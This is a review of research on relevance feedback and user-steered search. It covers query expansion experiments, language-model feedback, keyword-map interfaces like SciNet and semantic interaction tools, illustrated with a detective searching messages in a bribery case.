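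Later versions of Exquisitor combine feedback with typed, conversational search. In *Exquisitor*, Khan, Sharma and colleagues expect the two to help each other, since a typed query can find the first examples to mark, and marking results can teach users enough about the collection to write better queries. But in *Can Relevance Feedback, Conversational Search and Foundation Models Work Together*, Sharma, Khan and colleagues (2025) say that people rely too much on typing when feedback may work better. They propose using large pretrained models to expand and rewrite the typed queries.

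### Embeddings and language models

Text search now often uses a neural network to turn each message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Rocchio's formula still works because embeddings are vectors, which the system can average. But no single number in an embedding stands for "hotel". The detective in the worked example could see what had changed by reading the new query, but couldn't do the same with a revised embedding.

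Jedidi compared several kinds of feedback on 13 test collections, ranging from news to biomedical research. The table gives the average scores with Rocchio's formula. Scores go up to 100 and are higher when relevant results appear nearer the top.

| Search method | No feedback | Top 8 results assumed relevant | Language model selects relevant results | Language model writes 8 imaginary documents |
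|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 36.5 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 44.5 |
| Embeddings (Contriever) | 30.4 | 28.5 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| Embeddings further trained for search (Contriever MS-MARCO) | 40.4 | 36.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

In Jedidi's tests, when the system assumed that the top results were relevant, keyword search barely improved and both kinds of embedding search got worse. When a language model graded the top ten results and the system learned only from those with the highest grade, all three improved. The formula was the same, so the improvement came from better relevance judgements. This is encouraging for an analyst who marks results carefully, although the tests used a language model's judgements, not a person's.

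In the last column, the language model wrote documents that might answer the query, and the system learned from those instead of from real results. This scored highest, partly because the model could always write eight documents, while the search often found fewer good ones. When Jedidi limited the model to as many documents as the search had found, the advantage shrank or disappeared. With keyword search, real documents also scored higher than generated ones once the model had graded more than about 40 candidates. I expect real messages to have a further advantage in the bribery case, because an invented message about a bribe will contain the usual words for bribery and not this officer's private code.

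Tu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval*, offer an explanation for the poor results with embeddings. If one marked message is about a hotel and another is about an envelope, the hotel message's lack of envelopes reduces how far a plain average moves the query towards envelopes. In their analysis, if *K* messages each point in a different direction and the system gives each the same weight as the original query, averaging moves the query only 1/(*K* + 1) of the way in each direction, or one sixth with five messages. Their method lets each message affect only the direction it supports, which moves the query half of the way however many messages there are. It also gives some messages more weight than others and limits the total movement.

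The practical gain was small when the system simply assumed that its top five results were relevant. With an embedding model called BGE, plain averaging lowered the average score across 14 collections from 0.549 to 0.505, and adding more results lowered it further. The new method can prevent most of the damage from irrelevant results, but it scored only 0.552 with BGE, and with another model, Qwen, it did no better than using no feedback.

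Embeddings also let people give feedback on video in the same way as on text. In *AiSearch* (Koksal, Leong and colleagues, 2026), each thumbs-up combines the original text query with the chosen frame, and the average of these combinations becomes the new query. A thumbs-down removes the frame and any result whose similarity to it is above 0.95, but does not change the query. Koksal and colleagues tested how well the underlying models detect unusual events in surveillance footage, but reported no test of whether the feedback improves a search.

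### Where the loop breaks

The loop is least reliable at the start, when there are few marks. If the detective has marked only one message as relevant, the "mean relevant message" is that message, including any incidental mention of a birthday. Each wrong mark also has a larger effect on the query. Under Rocchio's formula with *β* at 0.75, a term with weight 1 in one message wrongly marked as relevant adds 0.25 to the query if three messages are marked relevant, but only 0.0125 if 60 are.

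Even a correct mark can be ambiguous, because it doesn't show why the item is relevant. When Zaher and colleagues searched for dogs using descriptions of whole images, the early results matched the example picture's main subject, cooking. They address this by having the user draw a box around the object. Using descriptions of smaller parts of each image raised average retrieval quality from 0.628 to 0.676 on one collection of cluttered photographs.

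Judging relevance is even harder when the user wants one particular item and can only say which results look closest to it. In *Robust Relevance Feedback for Interactive Known-Item Video Search*, Ma and Ngo (2025) explain that inconsistent answers can push the target further down the list, and that people find it hard to judge similarity the way an embedding does. Picking the best four of eight videos can take 22 comparisons, so their system shows four pairs and asks which video in each is closer to the target. It also estimates which of several embeddings agrees with each answer and ignores the others. In tests, more than 40% of targets that began between ranks 1,000 and 5,000 reached the top. But the users were simulated, and their answers came from a majority vote among the same embeddings, so the tests did not cover the other kinds of mistakes a tired detective will make.

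Feedback can also narrow the search too much, even when every mark is correct. If the system shows its most confident matches and the user marks them relevant, the query or classifier moves closer to them and the next results are similar. Precision stays high, but recall stops rising. In the bribery case, the detective might see page after page about cash and hotels while the message in which the officer refuses the money stays far down the ranking.

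*Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) measured this narrowing. It divided each category of images into 32 groups of similar pictures and counted how many groups the search had reached after 25 rounds of ten marks each. On one large collection with many rare categories, showing the most confident matches reached 77.6% of the groups. Showing the images the classifier was least sure about reached 80.4%, but most of those images were irrelevant, which is discouraging for a user. The paper's compromise starts with images that the classifier considers only just relevant, and reached 84.4%. On a collection of plant photographs, the compromise was barely better than showing the least certain images, and for small categories the most confident matches generally did well. These tests also used known labels instead of people's judgements.

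Jónsson and colleagues prefer to show the most confident matches, even if the classifier then needs more rounds to learn, because people find these matches easier to judge and learn more from seeing relevant items. Continuous active learning, a method for reviewing large document collections, similarly prioritises likely matches. This is reasonable for a detective who needs evidence today, but it makes it harder to notice when the search is narrowing.

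A detective can escape by starting again from a different example. This also avoids averaging messages about payments with messages about who knew, which may give a mean that resembles neither. *Exquisitor at the Video Browser Showdown 2025* (2025) describes a version that lets users run several searches in separate tabs. In the bribery case, the detective could keep one tab for payments, one for meetings and one for messages that point away from the suspect.

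## Do searchers do better when they can edit the feedback?

After the detective has marked some messages, the system might have 15 words to add to the query. "Envelope" and "hotel" are good clues, but "pitch" comes from messages about the officer's football team. The system can add all the words itself, which is called automatic query expansion, or let the detective choose which to add, which is called interactive query expansion. Researchers began comparing the two in the 1990s, and in several experiments people who chose the words did no better than the automatic system. This is surprising, because a detective who knows the case can see that "pitch" is useless.

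### Four versions of one search engine

The best-known experiment is *A Case for Interaction* (1996), by Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin of Rutgers University. Koenemann built four interfaces to one search engine, differing only in how they handled relevance feedback, as he describes in *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback* (1996). Sixty-four complete novices searched 75,000 Wall Street Journal articles. Each did two 20-minute tasks, at least one without feedback. The numbers of rounds come from *Studies of User Interaction with Relevance Feedback Systems*, in the textbook Modern Information Retrieval.

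| Version | What happened after the user marked articles as relevant | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing to mark; the user rewrote the query by hand | 8.2 |
| Hidden | The system added terms without showing them | 7.7 |
| Visible | The system added terms and listed them | 8.8 |
| Editable | The user decided which terms to add | 5.8 |

Koenemann and Belkin measured precision over the top 5, 10, 30 and 100 results. It was highest with the editable version of feedback, lowest without feedback, and in between with the hidden and visible versions.

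People who could see the added terms needed slightly more rounds than those who couldn't, perhaps because they could see the bad terms but had no direct way to remove them. Letting people choose the terms made a much bigger difference, cutting the average from 8.8 rounds with the visible version to 5.8 with the editable one. Total search times did not differ significantly, so people with the editable version must have spent longer on each round. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, a round took about 3.4 minutes with the editable version and 2.3 with the visible one. People probably spent the extra minute choosing terms, which spared them some bad searches.

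This is weaker evidence for editing than it first appears. The significant difference in precision that the textbook reports is between the editable version and no feedback at all, and part of that difference comes from the feedback itself. Koenemann concludes only that more control made searching more efficient "while maintaining or increasing effectiveness". The experiment also measured only precision, not recall.

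Every participant preferred having feedback to not having it. Several said they liked picking from suggested terms because it was lazier than thinking up their own, so they liked having less to do, which is different from wanting more control.

### Can people pick good terms?

In *Re-examining the Potential Effectiveness of Interactive Query Expansion* (2003), Ian Ruthven measured how much searchers could gain by choosing which suggested terms to add to a query. He simulated all 32,768 (2¹⁵) possible selections from 15 suggested terms for each query. Only 9 to 10% of them beat the best automatic method. That is around 3,000 selections per query, but a person choosing at random would miss them about nine times out of ten.

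Ruthven found that searchers were less likely than the system to pick effective terms, and that simple instructions on how to choose did not reliably help. Mark Magennis and Keith van Rijsbergen had reached a similar result in *The Potential and Actual Effectiveness of Interactive Query Expansion* (1997). They estimated that good term selection could produce a small but significant improvement over automatic expansion, which the inexperienced people they tested consistently failed to achieve.

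One reason is that a good search term doesn't always sound relevant. Suppose the planning committee meets on Thursdays, and "Thursday" appears in 15 of the detective's 60 relevant messages (25%) but in only 5% of the others. That makes it a useful term, but a detective who saw a list of words without those figures would probably delete "Thursday" as too ordinary and add "bribe", which nobody involved has ever written.

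Diane Kelly and Xin Fu of the University of North Carolina wondered whether people would choose better if they saw how each term was used. Kelly and Fu, in *Elicitation of Term Relevance Feedback*, asked 61 undergraduates in 2006 to build queries on difficult topics such as black bear attacks and cult lifestyles. Each student worked on ten topics. They wrote a first query and then expanded it using one of three interfaces:

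- a list of 20 suggested terms with checkboxes
- the same list, with a sentence from the news articles showing each term in use
- the sentences alone, with a box for typing in any words the student liked

The students never saw search results. Kelly and Fu ran the queries afterwards, which let them test the choice of terms separately from everything else people do when they search. For comparison, they also automatically added all 20 suggested terms to each student's first query.

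They measured precision in the top ten results and R-precision, which is precision at a depth equal to the number of relevant documents. In the bribery case, where 200 messages matter, R-precision would be the share of the first 200 results that are relevant. Precision and recall are equal at that depth, so R-precision gives some idea of both.

All three interfaces produced much better queries than the students' first attempts. With the plain list, R-precision rose from 19.2% to 26.4%, but adding all 20 terms automatically raised it to 26.1% with no effort from the student. Students who typed into the box got the best precision in the top ten, 44.8% against 42.4% for automatic expansion, or about one extra relevant result in every four searches. Kelly and Fu describe automatic expansion as better on recall-oriented measures and the typed terms as better for precision, but none of the differences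 between the students' terms and automatic expansion was statistically significant.

With the example sentences, students chose about five terms each, compared with about seven from the plain list, but their queries worked no better. Kelly and Fu suggest that beyond a certain number, extra terms add almost nothing.

They conclude that automatic expansion has the advantage because it achieves the same result without extra work for the searcher. That is right if only the next page of results matters. But a query with seven added terms performed as well as one with 20, and seven terms are easier to read, question and explain to a colleague. A detective who has to justify a search may think the extra work worthwhile even if it finds no more messages.

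In *Evaluating Sources of Query Expansion Terms*, the same researchers, Fu and Kelly, then looked more closely at the 20 students who had used the text box. They sorted the words these students had entered by source and tested each group of words separately.

| Added to the student's first query | Average length of query | R-precision | Precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 words | 19.9% | 33.9% |
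| All 20 of the system's terms | 24 words | 26.0% | 42.8% |
| Only the system's terms that the student had picked | 11 words | 24.4% | 45.5% |
| Only other words from the sentences | 8 words | 17.1% | 33.8% |
| Only words the student had thought up | 11 words | 15.2% | 27.4% |

In this experiment, the students made their queries worse when they added words they had thought of themselves. Adding only the terms they picked from the system's candidates helped about as much as adding all 20, and the differences between the two were not significant.

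### What does the searcher already know?

Those students knew little about their topics, rating their familiarity below two on average on a seven-point scale. By contrast, a detective six weeks into a case may know that the developer's boat is called *Marigold* or that the officer refers to his boss as "the dentist". No system could suggest these words until they appeared in a message that someone had marked.

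Research on people with questions of their own is more encouraging. Kelly and Fu describe an earlier study by Amanda Spink of people who searched with an intermediary's help. The most effective terms came from the users' own written questions, and retrieved about 82% of the relevant documents on average. In another earlier experiment, Kelly, Fu and a colleague asked searchers to say more about what they needed, and adding those words significantly improved the results. Hearst (2009), in *Query Reformulation*, reports that relevance feedback did far better still when it started from documents already known to be highly relevant. Ordinary users can't be expected to find such documents at the start, but a detective who has already read a few incriminating messages has something close to them.

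Knowledge also affects whether a query covers the whole question. In *Query exhaustivity, relevance feedback and search success*, Vakkari, Jones and colleagues (2004) divided each topic into its aspects. A search for eye damage from sunlight has two: the damage and the sunlight. The bribery case might have three (the money, the officer and the permit), and a query about cash and envelopes covers only the first.

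Twenty-six students searched for documents on four topics, with 20 minutes for each. In half of the searches, the system added its 15 best terms after the student had marked some results. In the other half, the student could delete terms from that list. After the first search, students found an average of 4.0 further relevant documents when they could delete terms, compared with 2.1 when they couldn't. The difference was statistically significant, and it is one of the clearest results in favour of interactive expansion.

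However, much of the gap arose because more of the interactive searches continued beyond the first expansion (29 of 43, compared with 11 of 41 automatic ones). Among the searches that continued, the interactive ones still found more documents (4.7 against 3.6), but the difference was not significant. Choosing terms may have kept people interested, which would be a real benefit. But students in the interactive searches also typed more words into their first query, before the system had offered them anything, so the two sets of searches may have differed from the start.

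When Vakkari and colleagues considered several factors together, the number of aspects of the topic a query covered affected how many more documents people found, but the type of expansion had no significant effect of its own. In the first round of expansion, students whose queries covered most aspects did better when they could delete terms, while students with narrow queries who had marked the right documents did better with automatic expansion. Such students who could delete terms removed about eight of the 15, more than anyone else, and in some cases probably threw out a whole aspect of the topic. The groups were small, some with six or seven searches, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

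It fits the bribery case well. A detective who thinks the case is about money might delete the suggested terms "drainage", "storeys" and "objections" as planning jargon, although they all come from messages about the permit. The query would then find the payments but not what they paid for, whereas automatic expansion would have kept those terms.

Searchers who know a case well can make a similar mistake. A detective convinced that the officer is guilty may delete "sorry" and "can't", which might have led to the message in which the officer turns down the money. None of these experiments tested people who had a theory to defend, so they don't show whether expertise improves the choice of terms more than confirmation bias harms it.

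Topic difficulty also matters, but studies disagree about how. Vakkari and colleagues summarise an experiment with 24 students in which interactive expansion worked better for complex topics and automatic expansion for simple ones. They also describe a study of 45 users in which adding terms was associated with better results on an easier topic but made no difference on a hard one. Choosing the terms may help people when a topic is hard for the machine, as long as they understand it themselves.

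### Why did people seldom use feedback?

Relevance feedback substantially improved results in laboratory tests without users, but few search engines offered it in its classic form, and people mostly ignored it when it was offered. Even the ten experienced searchers in an earlier study by Koenemann usually tried rewriting the query by hand before turning to feedback. In the textbook account, users of a library catalogue often marked a single document before asking for feedback, although the system worked best with several.

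Hearst thinks the main reason is that reading a result closely enough to judge its relevance takes more thought than glancing down the page and typing a new query, especially for someone who doesn't know the subject. Her other reasons are that the method helps some searches and harms others, and users dislike this inconsistency; that it mainly improves recall, which matters little to someone who wants one good web page; and that the web is so large that a simple query will often find a good page anyway.

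Most of these reasons don't apply to the detective, who needs recall, has only 10,000 messages and must read the promising ones anyway, so marking them takes little extra time. Hearst describes a test in which an expert spent three minutes per query choosing among documents already known to be highly relevant, and the results improved by 60%. Real investigators would start with worse material, but even a much smaller improvement would be worth three minutes to someone facing 28 hours of reading. So the low uptake on the web is a poor guide to what investigators would do, although the inconsistency would bother them too.

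*Iterative exploration, design and evaluation of support for query reformulation* (2001) describes four years of work by Belkin's group at Rutgers to make feedback easier to use. The group tested each version at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event where research groups test their systems on shared tasks. Users had to find as many different instances of a topic as possible. The first version added terms automatically. The next version suggested terms and let users choose, because Koenemann's participants had preferred that. It also let users mark documents as irrelevant, so that the system could suggest "bad" terms to count against a document. Even after a redesign made the suggestions more prominent, people used them less than the researchers had expected and did not find them very useful for the task.

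The group's last study compared two ways of producing the suggestions. One drew terms from documents the user had marked as relevant. The other, called Local Context Analysis, drew them from the top results without asking the user to judge anything. In both, the user decided which terms to add.

Belkin, in *Interface Techniques for Making Searching for Information More Effective*, later wrote that people accepted the suggestions better, were more satisfied and performed better when they didn't have to judge documents first. But the study's own abstract, in NIST's *Proceedings* (1999), reports no significant difference in preference or performance. People using Local Context Analysis typed significantly fewer terms of their own, and the researchers recommended it because it took less effort for the same result. The case for dropping the judgements is therefore that it saves effort, and there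 is little evidence that it improves what people find. Vakkari and colleagues add that some users had trouble understanding the terms that Local Context Analysis suggested.

Saving this effort has a drawback for an investigator. If the top results for "cash" come from the football team again, the detective can reject every football word, but that does not add "hotel" to the list.

Belkin, Cool and colleagues (2002), in *Rutgers Interactive Track at TREC 2002*, report that the more people interacted with a search system, the less satisfied they were with the results. They took this to mean that effort makes people unhappy, but the cause could also run the other way, since people whose searches are going badly have to keep trying. Belkin's group also changed the search page to ask people to describe their information problem instead of entering a query. People then wrote much longer queries,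 needed fewer rounds and were more satisfied. They still steered the search, but they did it once, at the start, in their own words.

Web search engines went furthest in reducing the effort asked of searchers. Hearst describes Prisma, a feature of the AltaVista search engine that offered up to 12 terms, each of which started a new search with one click. About 8,000 people saw it over five days. They used it in 25% of the sessions in which they refined a query, and this rose to 38% over the next two weeks. But they were no more likely than a control group to click on a result, the study's closest measure of whether searches had improved. In a test with 54 people, a different interface did improve precision, but it was slower and more tiring to use. It showed more than 40 terms and hid the results until the user had chosen from them.

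Hearst concludes that people use suggestions about 35% of the time they are offered. That figure is closer to the result of a laboratory study with 36 participants than to the rates in ordinary use. On the search engine Dogpile, suggestions produced 8.4% of queries, and people used Yahoo's search assistant about 6% of the time. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Dogpile did not report how often it offered a suggestion. Still, fewer than a third of users will probably accept suggestions in ordinary use.

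The timing of suggestions also matters. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Real-Time Query Expansion*, White and Marchionini compared an interface that suggested terms as people typed with one that waited until they had submitted the query and one that made no suggestions. Suggestions during typing led to better first queries and more use of query expansion, but White and Marchionini warn that designers need to introduce them with care. An early suggestion can also shape what the user decides to look for. This hardly matters when shopping, but in an investigation it may give the analyst an idea before they have formed their own.

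### Seeing, choosing and knowing

Researchers often ask whether "control" improves a search, but their experiments changed different things. *Experiments on interfaces to support query expansion* (Beaulieu, 1997) discusses the visibility of the system's operations separately from who controls them, and treats the user's mental load as a third issue. The user's knowledge is a fourth, because a person can see and edit a list of terms without knowing which ones are good.

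| Comparison | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Koenemann and Belkin: hidden and visible terms | Seeing | Slightly more rounds |
| Koenemann and Belkin: visible and editable terms | Choosing | Three fewer rounds |
| Kelly and Fu: terms with and without sentences | Seeing how each term is used | Fewer terms chosen, no significant change in results |
| Kelly and Fu: chosen terms and all 20 terms | Choosing, by people new to the topic | No significant change in results |
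| Ruthven: all possible selections | How well someone chooses | About one selection in ten beats the best automatic method |

The two comparisons about choosing seem to conflict because they measured different things. Koenemann and Belkin's participants needed fewer rounds of searching, and they could see the results of one choice before making the next. Kelly and Fu's students chose only once, before seeing any results, so they could not learn from a bad term. Choosing may therefore help people mainly by letting them correct mistakes as they go. This would also explain why people's prospects look so poor in Ruthven's result, which treats each selection as a single attempt.

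No comparison in the table tests both people who know a subject and people who don't, each with and without the ability to edit. For investigators, this is the most important missing experiment. Almost all the participants in the existing comparisons were students or novices working on someone else's question, so the results probably understate how useful editing would be to a detective.

All of these systems relied mainly on matching words. A language model can now expand a query in ways that are harder to edit. If a system learns from eight imaginary documents, as in Jedidi's tests, but doesn't show them, its users are in much the same position as those with Koenemann's hidden interface. The system could show the documents, but they would take much longer to read than 15 words, and a detective would struggle to tell which sentence was misdirecting the search.

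On the other hand, the detective can now steer with full sentences instead of single words. An instruction such as "include messages about football if they mention money or a meeting" expresses a condition that no selection from a list of 15 terms could. The nearest precedent is the Rutgers page that asked people to describe their problem, which was among the group's most successful designs. But the evidence for it is mostly about query length, effort and satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with control that doesn't change their results. A fair test of editing in language-model search would run each search with and without the detective's changes and compare how many of the 200 relevant messages each version finds.

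## Does it help to show the system's picture of what the analyst wants?

A search system that learns from marks and clicks estimates what its user wants, but usually doesn't show the estimate. Some systems display it and let the user correct it. Koenemann and Belkin's editable list of terms was a simple version that worked one query at a time. Later systems keep a running estimate, show how much weight each word has, and update the whole display after every correction.

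The usual argument for such displays is that people find it easier to recognise a useful option than to think of one. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) uses this argument to propose a design for visual control panels for language models, whose interfaces are now little more than an empty box. Researchers in Finland had already built and tested a search engine on the same principle in 2013.

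### A map of the search

*Supporting Exploratory Search Tasks with Interactive User Modeling*, by Ruotsalo, Athukorala and colleagues, describes SciNet, a search engine that covered more than 60 million scientific documents. The user types a query and gets a list of papers beside a round display of keywords. The closer a keyword is to the centre, the more relevant the system estimates it to be. Dragging a keyword to the centre gives it a weight of 1, and dragging it to the edge or beyond gives it 0. Clicking the centre updates both the keywords and the papers.

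On a display like this, the detective might see "cash" near the centre, "permit" further out and "football" missing. This would show what the software had learned from the football messages the detective skipped. But a keyword with a weight of 0 can't return to the display for the rest of the session, so a detective who discarded "football" in the first minute would not see it there again.

The Finnish group also built a fuller version called Intent Radar, which Ruotsalo, Peltonen and colleagues (2018) describe in *Interactive Intent Modeling for Exploratory Search*. An inner circle shows the ten keywords that make up the current estimate of what the user wants, and an outer ring shows up to 200 others that might matter next. To fill the ring, the system calculates how the relevance of every other keyword would change if the user gave full weight to each of the ten in turn. Keywords that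 would become more relevant after the same choice appear in the same direction, so the user can see roughly where a choice would lead before making it.

### Why the system offers keywords it is unsure about

SciNet estimates relevance by linear regression. It represents each keyword by the documents it appears in and works out which documents best account for the user's ratings so far. A keyword that appears in the same documents as highly rated keywords gets a high estimate, even if the user has never rated it.

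If the system always offered the keywords with the highest estimates, they would resemble the ones the user had already chosen, and the search would narrow. SciNet therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty. The total is an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest relevance a keyword could plausibly turn out to have. In the 2018 version, the calculation for each keyword has two steps:

*a* = *k*(*K*ᵀ*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*K*ᵀ

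score = *a* · *r* + (*c*/2)‖*a*‖

*K* is a table with a row for each rated keyword and a column for each document, *k* is the same kind of row for the keyword in question, *r* is the list of ratings, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first step gives *a*, which sets how much each rating counts towards the estimate. The constant *λ*, here 0.5, stops a few ratings from having too much influence. In the second step, *a* · *r* is the estimated relevance and the rest is the bonus, whose size depends on *c*, here 2. The length of *a*, ‖*a*‖, is greater when an estimate depends on one rating than when it draws on many similar ones.

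Suppose the detective has given five keywords a weight of 0.8 each. Four are payment keywords that all appear in the same messages, and the fifth is a planning keyword, "permit", which appears in different messages. For simplicity, every keyword's row has a length of 1.

| Unrated keyword | Appears in the same messages as | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "withdraw" | The four payment keywords | 0.71 | 0.44 | 1.16 |
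| "drainage" | "permit" | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| "tickets" | No rated keyword | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Drainage" has a lower estimate than "withdraw" but a higher score, so the system ranks it first. If the detective drags it off the display, the score of the next planning keyword falls to 0.89 and payment words come first again. The system has then tried a neglected direction, and the detective has had to correct it once.

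The bonus can't help with "tickets", because under this formula a keyword that shares no messages with any rated keyword always scores 0, however little information the system has about it. The method widens the search around keywords the detective has already rated, but it can't find a code word that the suspects use only in otherwise innocent messages. The detective has to type a new query to find such a word.

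### Did people find more, and write better answers?

*Directing Exploratory Search with Interactive Intent Modeling* (Ruotsalo, Peltonen and colleagues, 2013) reports the main experiment. Thirty graduate students each had 30 minutes to gather material for an essay on either robotics or semantic search. Each used one of three systems: the radial display, a plain list of ten keywords from the same model, or typed queries alone. The experts who set the tasks graded the answers from 0 to 5 without knowing which system each student had used. They also sorted the relevant documents into obvious ones, such as well-known overviews, and novel ones.

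The 2018 paper gives fuller results for what appears to be the same experiment, since the participants, topics and document counts all match.

| | Radial display | List of keywords | Typed queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade for answers (0–5) | 2.79 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Recall of novel documents | 9% | 8% | 3% |
| Precision | 65% | 79% | 71% |
| Queries and corrections per person | 38.9 | 21.2 | 8.7 |
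| "I feel in control to tell what I want" (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| "I am convinced that I found the right articles" (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Both versions with the model retrieved significantly more novel documents than typed queries. The average was 239 with the radial display and 80 with typed queries. People typed about the same number of queries with all three systems and used the keywords to redirect the search between queries. Precision did not differ significantly, so much of the gain came from getting through more results. The recall and precision figures imply that people saw about 500 documents with the radial display and about 300 with typed queries.

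Only the radial display led to better answers than typing queries alone, although people with the plain list retrieved nearly as many novel documents. Ruotsalo and colleagues think the display helped people understand how the topic fitted together. It showed 30% of the relevant keywords over the session, whereas the list showed 6%. But the two versions differed in the layout, the number of keywords and the preview of future directions, so the experiment can't show which of these improved the answers.

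The published significance tests also overstate the evidence for the better grades. With one grade per person and ten people per system, the test statistic could not exceed 155, but the paper reports 1,025.5 for the comparison with the list. The test must have counted several grades from each person as if they came from different people.

A second experiment in the 2018 paper supports the explanation that the display aids understanding. Twenty-four graduate students saw the results of ready-made queries, with or without the radial display, and had two minutes to pick keywords that summed up each topic. They couldn't steer the search. Experts rated the main topics students chose significantly higher when they had the display, but their subtopics were no better. Some of the benefit in the first experiment may have come from seeing the display rather than correcting it.

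The participants felt less confident with the display and trusted it less, but 16 of the 24 preferred it. In the first experiment, people who used it were also less convinced that they had found the right articles, although they had retrieved more. Ruotsalo and colleagues suggest that the display made people aware of directions they had no time to explore, or that they were cautious because the tool was unfamiliar. If the first explanation is right, the lower confidence would be useful in investigations, because a detective who has read only messages about payments should have some doubt.

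SciNet also did better in two other experiments, each with 20 people from universities. In one, Ruotsalo and colleagues compared it with a version that had no model. In 30 minutes, SciNet retrieved an average of 882 relevant documents per person, and the version without the model retrieved 552. In the other, people used both SciNet and Google Scholar, and experts rated the articles and subtopics chosen with SciNet as more relevant (3.27 against 2.68 on a five-point scale). Participants also felt more in control with SciNet (3.4 against 2.9). In the three-system experiment, by contrast, people with the radial display felt no more in control than those who typed queries. Google Scholar differs from SciNet in its documents, ranking and layout, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence of what the model itself contributed.

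### Learning from the way analysts arrange documents

Analysts often spread documents over a desk or a large screen and group related ones. In *Semantic Interaction for Visual Text Analytics*, Endert, Fiaux and North (2012) proposed that software learn from this arranging, so that analysts could steer a model without adjusting any settings. They called this semantic interaction.

The prototype ForceSPIRE places documents close together if they share important names, places or other terms. In one example, an analyst highlights a phrase about suspicious people at an airport, moves the document next to others about the airport and adds a note about a terrorist group. ForceSPIRE treats the highlighting as a sign that the terms in the phrase matter, and the move as a sign that the documents now next to each other are similar. It changes the weights of the terms accordingly and rearranges the other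 documents.

Unlike SciNet, ForceSPIRE deliberately hides the weights from the analyst and shows their effect through the layout. This is convenient, but it can make a wrong inference harder to spot. Suppose the detective moves a message about match tickets next to one about cash, suspecting a code. If the only word the two messages share is "Saturday", the software may give that word more weight and pull in a message about a child's birthday party. The software can only infer which features of the documents are consistent with the move, and Endert and colleagues don't claim that it can identify the analyst's reason.

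A user study in *Semantic Interaction for Sensemaking* (Endert, Fiaux and North, 2012) found that the keyword weights captured the users' reasoning and that the system helped them build a layout that reflected it. This is evidence that the model captures its user's reasoning, which matters for effective control.

*Semantic Interaction for Narrative Map Sensemaking* (Keith-Norambuena, German and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which 33 people, mostly students, had an hour to study 160 news articles about the 2021 protests in Cuba. Ten used a timeline, 13 used a map that linked events into storylines, and ten used a version of the map that learned from the way they added or removed links, fixed events in place or grouped them. Participants averaged 13.5 insights with the timeline, 16.9 with the plain map and 19.7 with the map that learned.

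The map that learned did significantly better than the timeline, but its lead over the plain map was not significant. The researchers estimate they would have needed about 20 people per group to confirm a difference of that size. People rated the learning map the most useful of the three and the hardest to use. One researcher identified and counted all the insights, but the count did not measure their importance.

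Some participants used the learning map to remove articles from sources they considered unreliable or sensational. This is a sensible use of an analyst's judgement, but also an easy way to discard inconvenient evidence. For example, the detective could remove every message from the officer's wife because she would defend him, and the map would then produce a tidier story.

Software can reduce misunderstandings by showing how it has interpreted the analyst's actions. *Semantic Prompting* (Tang, Tahmid and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, S-PRISM, which uses a language model to write a report from documents the analyst has arranged on screen. The analyst groups documents, highlights passages, adds notes and then clicks a button. S-PRISM displays the intent it has inferred, revises the report and highlights the changes.

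Tang and colleagues measured effective control by checking whether each of the user's moves changed the report as it should. In 35 test cases, 95% of the paragraphs that S-PRISM changed needed changing, compared with 75% for a system that rewrote the whole report each time. But only 68% of the moves had their intended effect, about the same as with the other system. S-PRISM ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, so the share might be higher with a current model.

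In a study with 14 people, S-PRISM often misinterpreted highlights. Participants expected a highlighted keyword to appear in the paragraph about that group of documents, but the system treated it as generally important and could put it anywhere. Six people worked around this by attaching notes saying where the keyword belonged. Three others produced less complete reports. Everyone agreed that the system should show its interpretation, although two people found the highlighted changes sufficient. But S-PRISM did not explain why some moves had no effect, and a detective who doesn't notice that a change is missing has no reason to add a note.

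### When experts correct the training data

Almost all these participants were working on someone else's topic. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, tested people who knew their subject: 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees with experience of treating diabetes. They gave them a model that predicts whether a patient has the disease, with a dashboard showing which risk factors the model relied on and what was wrong with its training data. The dashboard showed the model's picture of patients, not of what the user wanted.

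Half the participants steered the model by hand. They chose which factors it should use, such as age or blood pressure, and set upper and lower limits to exclude doubtful values. The other half used automated steering, in which the software found problems in the data and proposed corrections for participants to review and select. Both groups had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

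People who steered by hand were more likely to produce a model more accurate than the default (84%, compared with 67% of those with automated steering). On average, 71% of a person's attempts by hand improved the model, compared with 51% with automated steering. Steering by hand took significantly more clicks, but not significantly more attempts. Trust was about the same in both groups and did not correlate significantly with the accuracy people achieved.

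This is some of the best evidence that direct control helps people who understand the subject. It doesn't show that their expertise was the reason, because no non-experts did the same task. People in the automated group also had some control, since they chose among the corrections.

Accuracy is also a doubtful measure here, because the training data contained many more people without diabetes than with it. Balancing the two groups can lower a model's accuracy while helping it detect more of the people with diabetes. Manual steering may therefore have produced models that were more accurate but no better at detecting diabetes.

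Some participants worried about having too much control, and one said that incorrect changes to medical data "can be too risky". Bhattacharya and colleagues share the concern and recommend combining manual and automated steering, asking users' coworkers to approve changes, and letting users undo them, but they did not test these measures. Their study used one small dataset, and most participants were in their twenties.

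### Would the results hold in an investigation?

The researchers who built these systems also tested them, usually against a simpler version they had built themselves. Using a simpler version makes it easier to isolate the effect of the added features, but researchers who run their own tests can choose tasks that suit their design. Participants in the SciNet study had to cover many sides of a topic, which a keyword map is well suited to, and Ruotsalo and colleagues limit their conclusions to searches of that kind. They also acknowledge that people may have paid more attention to the display because it was new. None of the controlled tests lasted long enough to show whether the benefit persists over months of use.

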